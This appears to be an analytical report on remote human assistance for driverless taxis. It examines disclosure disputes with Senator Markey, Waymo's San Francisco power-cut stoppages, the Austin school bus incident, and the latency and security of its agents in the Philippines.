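The share of time a car needs an operator is more useful than the number of requests, because fan-out can be calculated directly from it. If a car needs an operator 2–4% of the time, one operator can serve at most 25 to 50 cars, before any allowance for waiting. Cruise's two figures are also consistent with each other. At an average of 10 mph, a car covers 4.5 miles in 27 minutes, and 2–4% of that time is 32 to 65 seconds per session.

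Waymo's upper limit of 106 seconds per trip is about 4.4% of driving time. Each trip accounts for about ten miles of driving, including the distance without a passenger, which takes 40 minutes at 15 mph. Waymo's cars may well need much less help in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023, but Waymo's published staffing figures are too broad to show it.

### The dispute over disclosure

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often operators help their vehicles. The office argues that lawmakers, regulators and the public need this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are and what risks they pose. It was most concerned about Tesla's refusal, because Tesla's operators can drive its vehicles remotely and because the company sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that still needs constant human supervision.

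The companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding this information. Waymo says in its reply that disclosing request rates and staffing ratios would show rivals how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to grow. Tesla and May Mobility make similar claims about trade secrets. Nuro adds that disclosing operational details could create security weaknesses or compromise privacy.

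Some of Waymo's reasons for secrecy are sound. It records request rates by city and time of day, and a rival could use them to find out where its cars struggle. An attacker might also want to know when the operators are busiest. But Waymo could answer Markey's question with a yearly national average, which would reveal little about either. WeRide and Pony.ai, which compete in the global market Waymo describes, have given investors their ratios. Waymo called its own ratio confidential, but the same letter gave its fleet size and the number of agents on duty, which are enough to estimate it.

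Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. This is a good objection to publishing only that number, but Waymo could also report how many requests an agent answered, how many of the answers changed the car's path, and how long the car was stationary while it waited. May Mobility's complaint that the companies' figures aren't comparable is a reason to adopt a common definition. Without one, a company whose cars request help early and often, as a precaution, would look worse than one whose cars rarely do.

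The Senate report has a related weakness, since it treats frequent help as evidence against a company's claims of autonomy. Some requests have nothing to do with a car's ability to drive itself, such as when an agent is asked to check whether a passenger has left a mess on the seat. A low rate of requests isn't always reassuring either, because engineers can lower it by programming the car to request help in fewer situations. To judge safety, regulators would also need to know how often operators gave wrong answers and how often the vehicle acted on them.

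The companies do release favourable information. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen "materially", and Motional gave him the share of static obstacles, which was shrinking. Neither provided the underlying rates, so outsiders cannot check how large the improvements are.

After its cars stopped in San Francisco streets during a power cut in December 2025, Waymo first claimed that data on the stoppages were confidential. Three weeks later, it disclosed the data in a public filing to the Public Utilities Commission, but reserved the right to keep similar data in its quarterly reports secret.

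Companies could share the figures without publishing everything. Interiano offered Markey's staff a briefing that would protect Aurora's commercial information, and Tesla was willing to discuss other channels. A regulator could collect detailed figures in confidence and publish totals based on the same definitions for every company. Private briefings alone would let officials ask better questions, but a city deciding whether to admit a service would still have to rely on the company's own account.

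## Two failures: the San Francisco power cut and the Austin school bus

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars began to stop at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, and they waited too long for answers from remote agents. Just over three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote agent, who gave a wrong answer. The car should not have acted on that answer, but it drove past the bus while children were boarding.

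### Why the cars stopped in San Francisco

The power cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). The number of traffic lights that failed is harder to establish. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) claims that its cars crossed "more than 7,000 dark signals" that day. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported this as 7,000 darkened intersections. Waymo's figure appears to count crossings, so a junction that fifty cars passed would count fifty times. SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025), from the city's transport agency, mentions only "many intersections".

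Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller power cuts.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

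| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin phoning its hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
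| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out towards Natoma and 7th Streets; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car later blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless cars causing trouble than at any other time that day |

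Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But according to the city's records, firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car before 5 p.m. so that other units could get in. That car may have stopped for a reason other than an unanswered request.

Waymo doesn't explain why requests surged at about 5 p.m. It was around sunset, and demand for taxis may have been rising on the last Saturday before Christmas.

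Fortune reported from videos on social media that some cars put on their hazard lights and stopped before the junction, while others stopped in the middle of it and drivers had to swerve around them. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. KQED and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops, about two per car.

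Waymo cautions that some of these stops had nothing to do with dark signals. A car stuck behind another vehicle in a traffic jam could also meet the definition, and nobody can be sure that the car needed help without reviewing each stop. This is a fair reason not to count all 1,593 stops as failures of remote assistance.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but that percentage doesn't show how long the cars had waited. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted more than 53 hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

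### Ambulances, fire engines and the hotline

The ambulance in the timeline arrived 40 minutes late. Staff first phoned Waymo at 5:28 p.m. to ask it to move the car, and phoned again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come.

San Francisco's firefighters may have to take several steps to move a stopped driverless car, each of which takes a crew away from the emergency. They usually try to direct the car with hand signals first. If that doesn't work, they try to speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's representative can't move the car remotely, the company may release control so that firefighters can move it themselves.

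The city's emergency dispatchers can also phone a Waymo hotline. That evening they called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked a city public transport vehicle, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes. The agency says the count is too low because its staff put running the service ahead of filling in reports. It also accepts that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

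Waymo's description was milder. Its representative Jack Stoddard acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records identify three, so the phrase is accurate as a count, but one involved an ambulance and the other two involved fires.

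The hotline had already failed in June 2025, on a day without a citywide power cut. The city had asked driverless car companies to keep away from an area, and dispatchers called Waymo five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

At the March hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. This made the backlog worse, because dispatchers knew which car was in front of an ambulance but couldn't get through to report it.

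### Why the usual number of agents was not enough

Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" in handling many requests at once. A small pool of agents can serve many cars only if the cars need help at different times, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem in the same hour.

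A rough calculation suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their total number. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a one-minute request, agents would have had about 117 hours of extra work. Spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., that work would have occupied 11 agents, and Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide two months later.

But the requests bunched together in the early evening, when the agents also had to serve Waymo's other cities. If 20 agents were free for San Francisco, they could answer 1,200 one-minute requests an hour, but only 400 if each request took three minutes because the junction was dark and crowded. Waymo's account doesn't say how many requests came in or how many agents were on duty that evening, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these effects contributed.

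Mobile network failures may have slowed the answers further. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Lightsource said the effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and didn't mention the network. The cause matters because adding agents can shorten a queue without helping a car that has no connection.

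The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford University (Stanford CIS) noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street could mean freeing them in a particular order. An agent who takes requests from a general pool may give the third car in a line permission to go while the first is still waiting, which leaves the third car blocked. To sort out such a line, somebody has to look at the whole street, and that isn't part of handling one car's request.

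In San Francisco, the cars caused much of the harm by stopping. A stationary car at a dark junction may be unlikely to hit anyone, but it can still block an ambulance. How long a car can safely wait therefore depends on the street and who else needs to use it.

Suspending the service didn't solve this immediately. Cars already out still had to find a parking place or drive to a depot, often through more dark junctions, and reports to the city peaked after the suspension. Waymo presents the suspension as its own decision. KTVU's *San Francisco mayor asked Waymo to remove robotaxis during outage* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked the company to act. Lurie said Waymo responded well once the city told it about the problems, but needed to be more proactive.

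### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars send requests to staff. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which lets cars cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about failed signals also triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act before a long queue forms. Such an alert might have shortened the 55-minute gap between the surge and the suspension.

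This addresses the cause of the backlog more directly than hiring agents would, but it also removes a human check from some junctions. During the power cut, parking control officers directed traffic at some of them, and a car that treats such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop could go when an officer wants it to wait. The November 2026 recall, which partly concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, shows that Waymo's system has difficulty with this.

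Koopman (2026) argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the more readily a company's cars request help, the more extra staff it needs for a surge in requests. But if the company discourages requests to save staff, a car may fail to request help when it should. He therefore thinks it is harmful for managers to make reducing the number of requests a target.

Waymo also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training, introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and improved its staffing for major incidents. Sam Cooper, its manager for incident response, couldn't say at the hearing how many people it had added. He also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software, which both the fire and emergency management departments had recommended. On the evening of the power cut, the city sent two such messages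 about the fire near Grant Avenue within five minutes.

The supervisors who questioned Waymo also worried about its agents in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, replied that the agents' location "had no implications" for the outage, and that Waymo could add agents to match demand. Nothing in the published record contradicts him on location, and a queue builds up the same way wherever the agents sit. His second claim is harder to accept, because Waymo didn't add enough agents in time during the December outage.

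Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking on driverless taxis. The city disagrees and wants compulsory emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Missy Cummings likewise argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. The city has the stronger case because Waymo could already have learned from smaller power cuts and a failed hotline.

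### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, published a preliminary account of the Austin incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 3 March. According to the report, the incident happened on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather. At that point, the street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane, no central divider and a 35 mph speed limit.

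A westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and the two stop signs on its side extended. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth passenger vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus, whose stop signs were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and none hit anyone.

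The car's first reaction was therefore right, and better than the other vehicles'. The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No". Its account doesn't give the time between question and answer or describe the pictures on the agent's screen. The agent may have misread the image, or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus was inactive, but both explanations are guesses until the investigation is complete. That may take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, or up to two years by Koopman's estimate.

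The incident came after Waymo had tried to correct a similar fault. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus and then moved on before it had switched off its signals. The Austin car did the same, but only after a remote agent had answered its query. A software update that improved how cars recognise buses would not necessarily prevent an agent's mistake.

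More incidents followed. One on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB added another from 25 March to its investigation, as Talk1370 (2026) reported. On 9 November, the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It isn't clear how many of these cases involved an agent advising the car.

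Waymo defends its wider record by pointing out that none of the Austin incidents under investigation led to a collision. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals can't be compared directly. Koopman roughly estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's rate was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The disagreement can't be settled without knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo cars and human drivers had each met.

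The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Agreeing would have lost Waymo some morning business, but it would have removed the risk until the fix was shown to work.

### Whether vehicles reject unsafe advice

All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey assured him that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, according to his office's report. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote more cautiously that its system "can" reject suggestions if it determines that this is appropriate. The Austin case disproves the general assurance but is compatible with Waymo's narrower statement.

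The companies' claim is most convincing for advice about where to go, as when Waymo's car held back for a cyclist. In Austin, the agent's "No" may not have conflicted with anything the car could detect in its path. The law requires drivers to wait for a school bus because a child they can't see may step out, so an empty lane ahead doesn't make passing safe.

The car could still have given its own suspicion more weight. Suppose it had put the chance that the bus's signals were active at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

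(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

So even with a very accurate agent, there would be about a 16% chance that children were boarding. The NTSB hasn't published how confident the car was, and these percentages are only an illustration. They show that one answer from the agent may not be enough when the car already has strong evidence for the opposite.

A second agent who also answered "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.4% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but both could misread the same poor image. Alternatively, the car could wait until the bus moves off. Waiting unnecessarily causes a short delay, while passing wrongly could kill a child, so the car should need more evidence to set off than to stop.

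Asking two agents doubles the work for each question, and waiting longer keeps a car in a traffic lane. Applying either remedy to every dark traffic light would have made the San Francisco backlog worse. A company would have to reserve them for questions where a wrong answer could kill someone, such as those about school buses.

### The agent's location and licence

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent in the Austin case held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Both questions are reasonable in general, because Waymo requires its overseas agents to hold only a local licence, and the average one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for those agents and 150 for agents in the United States.

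But this agent was in Michigan. According to the same Senate report, the overseas agents are the ones who need only a local licence, so the agent in Novi probably held an American one, although the NTSB doesn't say so in its account. The agent also didn't need to know what Texas law requires drivers to do, because the question on the screen was only whether there was a school bus with active signals.

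Network delay is an unlikely explanation too. The bus had its signals on when the first cars passed it and still had its stop signs out when the Waymo car set off. A picture 150 milliseconds or even a few seconds old would have shown much the same scene. Only a frozen or much older picture could have misled the agent, and the NTSB has not reported one.

The case is therefore weak evidence against using overseas staff. It isn't evidence for using them either, because one mistake in Michigan doesn't show how often agents in the Philippines make mistakes. Comparing the two groups would require Waymo to publish each group's error rate on the same type of question.

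### Whether advice amounts to driving

Koopman thinks the industry draws the line between driving and assisting in the wrong place. His main example is an earlier incident in San Francisco, when a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap involving a vehicle with the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt.

Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter a junction on red normally counts as the driver and gets the blame for what follows. In this case, the remote assistant supplied the decisive fact. Koopman concludes that a person whose input can directly cause a crash is in some sense a driver, whatever the company calls the job. He sees a range of roles with no sharp boundary between them, but suggests that for current systems, all remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving.

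The Austin case fits this argument closely. The car stopped and stayed there until the agent answered, and the answer led it to go. The agent didn't steer or brake, but had more influence over whether the car broke the law than over how it moved.

The industry's reply relies on J3016, which counts information and advice as assistance. The NTSB used the same definition in its account of the Austin incident. The companies add that their systems can drive safely without remote help and can reject it.

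A good everyday argument supports their side. A passenger who wrongly tells a driver that the light is green hasn't become the driver, and neither has a road worker who waves a car into the wrong lane, though both may share the blame. A person can therefore cause a crash by giving bad information without driving the car, which is a problem for Koopman's broadest claim.

The comparison with a passenger helps Waymo less than it first appears to, however. A human driver can check the light and is expected to, whereas the Austin car had already checked the bus's signals and referred the question to a person to settle. J3016 counts recognising objects and events as part of the dynamic driving task. An agent who recognises a bus's signals for the car therefore does a small part of that task, even though the standard treats similar help, such as identifying an empty bag, as assistance.

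Koopman is right that such an agent shares responsibility for safety, but it is useful to distinguish this work from driving. A remote driver has to follow one vehicle from moment to moment, which requires a fast connection. The Austin agent needed a clear picture, enough time and a well-designed question. A regulator that treats the two jobs as the same could set strict limits on delay for agents whose mistakes have little to do with delay.

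Another Waymo incident, in January 2026, shows how hard the boundary is to apply. A car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The car had braked by itself before the agent became involved. Koopman's suggestion would class the agent's directions as driving, while J3016 would class them as assistance if the car's own system carried out the movement. In either case, the agent needed to know that nobody was in the way.

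Koopman doesn't want companies to blame every crash on their remote assistants, whom he calls "semi-disposable", especially when the assistants live outside the jurisdiction where the crash happened. In Austin, the agent gave the wrong answer, but Waymo wrote the question, chose what the agent would see and decided that a single "No" was enough to let the car go.

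## Waymo's operators in the Philippines: delay, outages and security

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey asked Waymo and six other companies whether any of their remote operators worked outside the United States. He got part of Waymo's answer the next day, at a Senate commerce committee hearing on driverless cars. Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) for Waymo covered the company's crash record, the jobs it creates and its Chinese competitors, but not remote assistance. Markey asked about it, and Peña said that some agents worked abroad and, when pressed, that they were in the Philippines. Peña had no precise figures, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026), and a Waymo spokesman declined to give any.

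Waymo had already described its remote agents in a May 2024 blog post, quoted in NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*. The agents' location was new information, but some reports also wrongly described them as drivers. NDTV wrote that Waymo's cars can switch to remote drivers. Sims made the same mistake in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* and corrected it on 10 February. The difference matters because a slow or hijacked connection is far more dangerous if the remote worker is steering the car.

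Waymo told Markey in its reply of 17 February that it has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two unnamed Philippine cities. About half its agents work in the Philippines, where contractors oversee them under Waymo's direct supervision. The use of contractors may explain why CleanTechnica (2026) found earlier that month that Philippine trade records listed no Waymo entity.

### Where the delay comes from

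A remote agent always sees the street slightly late. The car has to capture a picture, compress it and send it over the mobile network to a mast. The picture then travels through internet routers and long-distance cables to the centre, where the agent's computer unpacks and displays it. The agent's answer returns the same way, but it contains far less data than video.

The Philippines is about 12,000 km from Waymo's cities in the western United States. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A signal therefore needs at least 12,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.06 seconds, or 60 milliseconds, to cover that distance by cable, however fast the computers at either end are.

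Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A signal spends about 10 milliseconds in the fibre to reach an American centre 2,000 km from the car and about 60 to reach the Philippines, so the straight-line distance explains about half of the 100-millisecond gap. Longer cable routes and additional equipment along the way presumably explain the rest.

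In its letter to Markey, Waymo argued that physical distance matters much less than "network distance", noting that its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency, 150 milliseconds. This is weak evidence, because 1,000 miles of fibre adds only about 8 milliseconds, which would hardly show in a rounded figure. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own numbers undermine its argument, since the overseas latency, 250 milliseconds, is two-thirds higher. The office is right that the distance to the Philippines adds delay, but 150 of those 250 milliseconds would remain if Waymo moved every overseas agent to Michigan.

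Motional's figures also suggest that much of the delay isn't caused by distance. Its signals take 220 milliseconds longer to reach the operator than to return over the same distance, most likely because compressing and sending video takes time. Waymo designs its collision alerts to arrive in about 100 milliseconds, which is shorter than its median delay even for American centres, perhaps because an alert doesn't need to include video.

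At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds. That is less than a third of its length and far less than it travels while an operator works out what is happening.

### Typical delays and rare long ones

Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case delays. The table combines their letters with the answers they later gave his staff, and adds the distance a vehicle would cover at 30 mph:

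| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 1.3–1.9 m; worst case 6.7 m |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | Not published | 2.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms (median) | Not published | 3.4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not published | 4.0 m; 1.1 m |
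| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | Worst case 4.5 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published | – |

Motional's operators all work in Las Vegas, yet its pictures take longer to arrive than Waymo's median delay for the Philippines. But the companies may not have timed the same steps. Waymo counts the time to transmit "a piece of information" and doesn't specify whether this includes compressing the video or in which direction it measured.

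The Senate report treats Waymo's medians as averages, but a median is the middle value. Half of all messages take longer, and the median doesn't show how much longer. For example, two centres could both have a median of 250 milliseconds. At the first, every message takes between 200 and 300 milliseconds. At the second, 99 out of 100 do, and the hundredth takes five seconds. The second centre's average would still be only about 300 milliseconds, but if it handled 20,000 messages a day, 200 of them would take five seconds.

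Markey's office warned that May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds might be too slow. May Mobility looks worst in the table partly because it disclosed this figure. Waymo did not disclose its longest delays, which could be shorter or much longer, so nobody outside the company can tell whether long delays are more common at the Philippine centres. Even a worst-case figure is uncertain, because a message may never arrive if the connection fails. More useful measures would be how long the slowest 1% and 0.1% of messages take at each centre, and how often connections drop.

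Many of the rare long delays probably start at the car, where the radio signal may be weak behind a tall building or too many phones may be using the same mast near a crowded stadium. An agent in Arizona would experience these delays too. The longer route to the Philippines adds more places where something can go wrong, but Waymo hasn't published enough to show how much this matters.

### What research on remote driving shows

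Most research on latency concerns remote driving. Markey's main evidence is a 2019 conference paper by Neumeier and co-authors, *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters*. His letter of 3 February cites it for the finding that a 300-millisecond delay can reduce driving performance. The later Senate report cites it for the stronger claim that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. The first claim is easier to defend because the danger from poorer steering also depends on the vehicle's speed and surrounding traffic.

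Working remote drivers also find delay difficult. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 of them at five companies and interviewed four. Eleven of the 16 found remote driving more stressful than supervising an automated vehicle from inside it, and none found it less stressful. Some felt used to the delay after one or two drives, while others needed months. Delay was still their largest challenge once they had experience. The sample was small, and it may understate the problem because it included only people who still did the job.

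Hardin and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which the driver's workload rose sharply once total delay exceeded 150 milliseconds. Variation in the delay may matter even more than its length, because a driver can learn to compensate for a constant delay by steering slightly early, but not for a changing one. The drivers they interviewed recommended that the vehicle's top speed adjust automatically to the state of the network.

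These findings are a strong argument against driving cars remotely from the Philippines. If the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, a driver there would see the effect of each steering movement half a second late. The findings also count against driving from Michigan, where the round trip would take about 300 milliseconds. Waymo told Markey that remote driving is far more sensitive to latency than the work its agents do.

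The delay affects every correction a remote driver makes, but an agent who identifies a bag or suggests a path answers only once. If the agent takes five seconds to decide, the car receives the answer 5.3 seconds after its request if the agent is in the United States and 5.5 seconds after if the agent is in the Philippines. Agents' decision times probably differ from one another by much more than 0.2 seconds.

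Whether the research applies therefore depends on what the agents do, and Koopman disputes Waymo's account. At the hearing, Peña called an agent's guidance "just one additional input". Koopman thinks such an input can amount to driving, and suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 of J3016's scale for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. At Level 2, a human driver must constantly supervise the system. If Waymo's agents had that duty, the delay would be a serious problem, but answering a question for a stopped car isn't constant supervision.

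The Senate report found no established limit for delay in remote assistance. A limit on transmission time alone would miss most of the problem, because an agent who takes 20 seconds to answer over a fast connection would still meet it. A better rule would limit how old the information behind an answer can be when the vehicle acts on it. May Mobility's letter to Markey describes a similar safeguard, in which its system blocks commands that have expired.

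### When a centre or a cable fails

Markey's February letter also warned that weather and natural disasters can disrupt the connection. The Philippines has frequent typhoons and earthquakes, and its data traffic with the United States crosses the Pacific, mostly through undersea cables. If an anchor or an earthquake breaks a cable, network operators can reroute the data, but the new route may be slower or congested. News outlets do not seem to have reported any outage at Waymo's Philippine centres, although a brief one could easily go unnoticed.

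Waymo's four centres back one another up. If one fails, Waymo's system automatically reassigns its work to another, and the company can call in more agents. Waymo also monitors the connections and has procedures for switching centres if one becomes too slow. It hasn't published how long a switch takes or how often it tests switching.

The number of agents left after a failure matters as much as the switch. With about 70 agents on duty and four centres of equal size, losing one centre would leave about 52 agents, and losing both Philippine centres would leave about 35. If 40 agents were busy on an ordinary evening, 52 could take over the work. With only 35, the queue would grow until more agents arrived or fewer cars needed help.

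An outage in the Philippines could remove a larger share of Waymo's agents when it is night in the United States. It is daytime in the Philippines then, so Waymo could use its staff there to avoid American night shifts. Waymo doesn't report how it divides the shifts, but if most of the agents on duty at 3 a.m. in Phoenix are in the Philippines, the American centres would have to take over more work with fewer people than during the day.

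American agents can take over the simple requests handled in the Philippines, but nobody there could do the Event Response Team's work if the American centres failed together.

Operating from two Philippine cities protects against outages only if the same event doesn't disable both. CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) points out that companies can split their operations between Luzon and the Visayas, two of the country's main island groups, to keep working during a local outage. This is general advice and doesn't confirm where Waymo's centres are. Even centres on different islands could depend on the same undersea cable or contractor.

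A single American centre isn't necessarily safer. Motional runs all its remote assistance from one centre in Las Vegas, and May Mobility runs its own from its headquarters in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A fire or local power cut could stop either company's assistance entirely, while Waymo would still have three centres if it lost one. Tesla has centres in Austin and Palo Alto, and Aurora has them in Texas and Pittsburgh, so both have a backup within the United States.

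Waymo says that if every connection fails, its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's office sees such plans as an implicit admission that driverless vehicles depend on timely human help, and questions whether a vehicle can always reach a safe place without it. The plan should work for a car that is driving normally when the connection fails, but a car that has already requested help getting around an obstacle may be unable to reach the kerb until someone answers.

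### Hostile access

In the same letter, Markey warned that hostile people could physically seize an overseas centre, gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" and use them as weapons. He also argued that locating centres abroad makes hacking more likely.

Waymo described several protections in its reply. It encrypts all communication between its cars and the centres, and each side must verify the other's identity. Agents work on company computers and log in with a physical security device as well as a password or similar check. They can use only the tools they have passed a test for, and they can't change their own permissions. Waymo also bans personal devices from the operations floor and restricts entry with badges. The 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD also covered cybersecurity.

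Encryption protects messages from someone who taps a cable, and it works equally well under the Pacific and under Arizona. It doesn't protect against an agent who takes a bribe, or intruders who force an agent to stay logged in, because their messages would be properly encrypted and come from an approved computer. They could then do only as much damage as an agent's control over the car allows.

Waymo says its agents in the Philippines can neither drive a car nor use the 2 mph tool, and that its cars can reject unsafe guidance. If this is accurate, an intruder in a Philippine centre couldn't simply steer a car into a crowd.

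Such an intruder could still do harm. The Austin school bus case shows that a car may act on a false answer to a question it can't settle by itself, so intruders could tell many cars at once that a bus's signals were off. They could also leave requests unanswered so that cars blocked streets across a city. Waymo would have to notice the pattern and disconnect the centre, which its backup system should make easier. It logs every interaction and audits them regularly, but a later audit wouldn't stop an attack in progress.

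The same danger exists at an American centre. Tesla requires a physical security device to log in, but an intruder who took over one of its desks in Texas might be able to do more harm than one in the Philippines, because Tesla's operators can drive a car directly at low speed, while Waymo's operators in the Philippines can only answer questions.

The Office of Congressman Buddy Carter (2026) asked the US transportation secretary to investigate the use of overseas agents, partly because they are "not subject to U.S. jurisdiction". This is a reasonable concern about individual agents. American investigators would need Philippine cooperation to search a centre or question its staff, and a Philippine court could order a contractor to hand over records. But Waymo is subject to American law wherever its agents work, so a regulator could hold it responsible for what its contractors do and require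 it to keep the records in the United States.

### Passengers' data and street footage

Carter also asked whether foreign staff can see or hear passengers. Markey had raised a similar question about pictures and sound from inside the car, and asked each company how long it keeps the data and who can access it.

Waymo explained in its reply who can log in, but not how long it keeps the pictures or what agents can see inside a car. Agents presumably need a view of the cabin to check whether a car is empty or clean. Agents in the Philippines may well be doing these simple checks, although Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

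Other companies gave clearer answers than Waymo did. Motional's operators have no access to cameras or microphones inside the vehicle. Once a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to its agents. Waymo could adopt either rule without closing a centre, though if it switched off the cabin cameras it would need another way to find a forgotten bag or a sleeping passenger.

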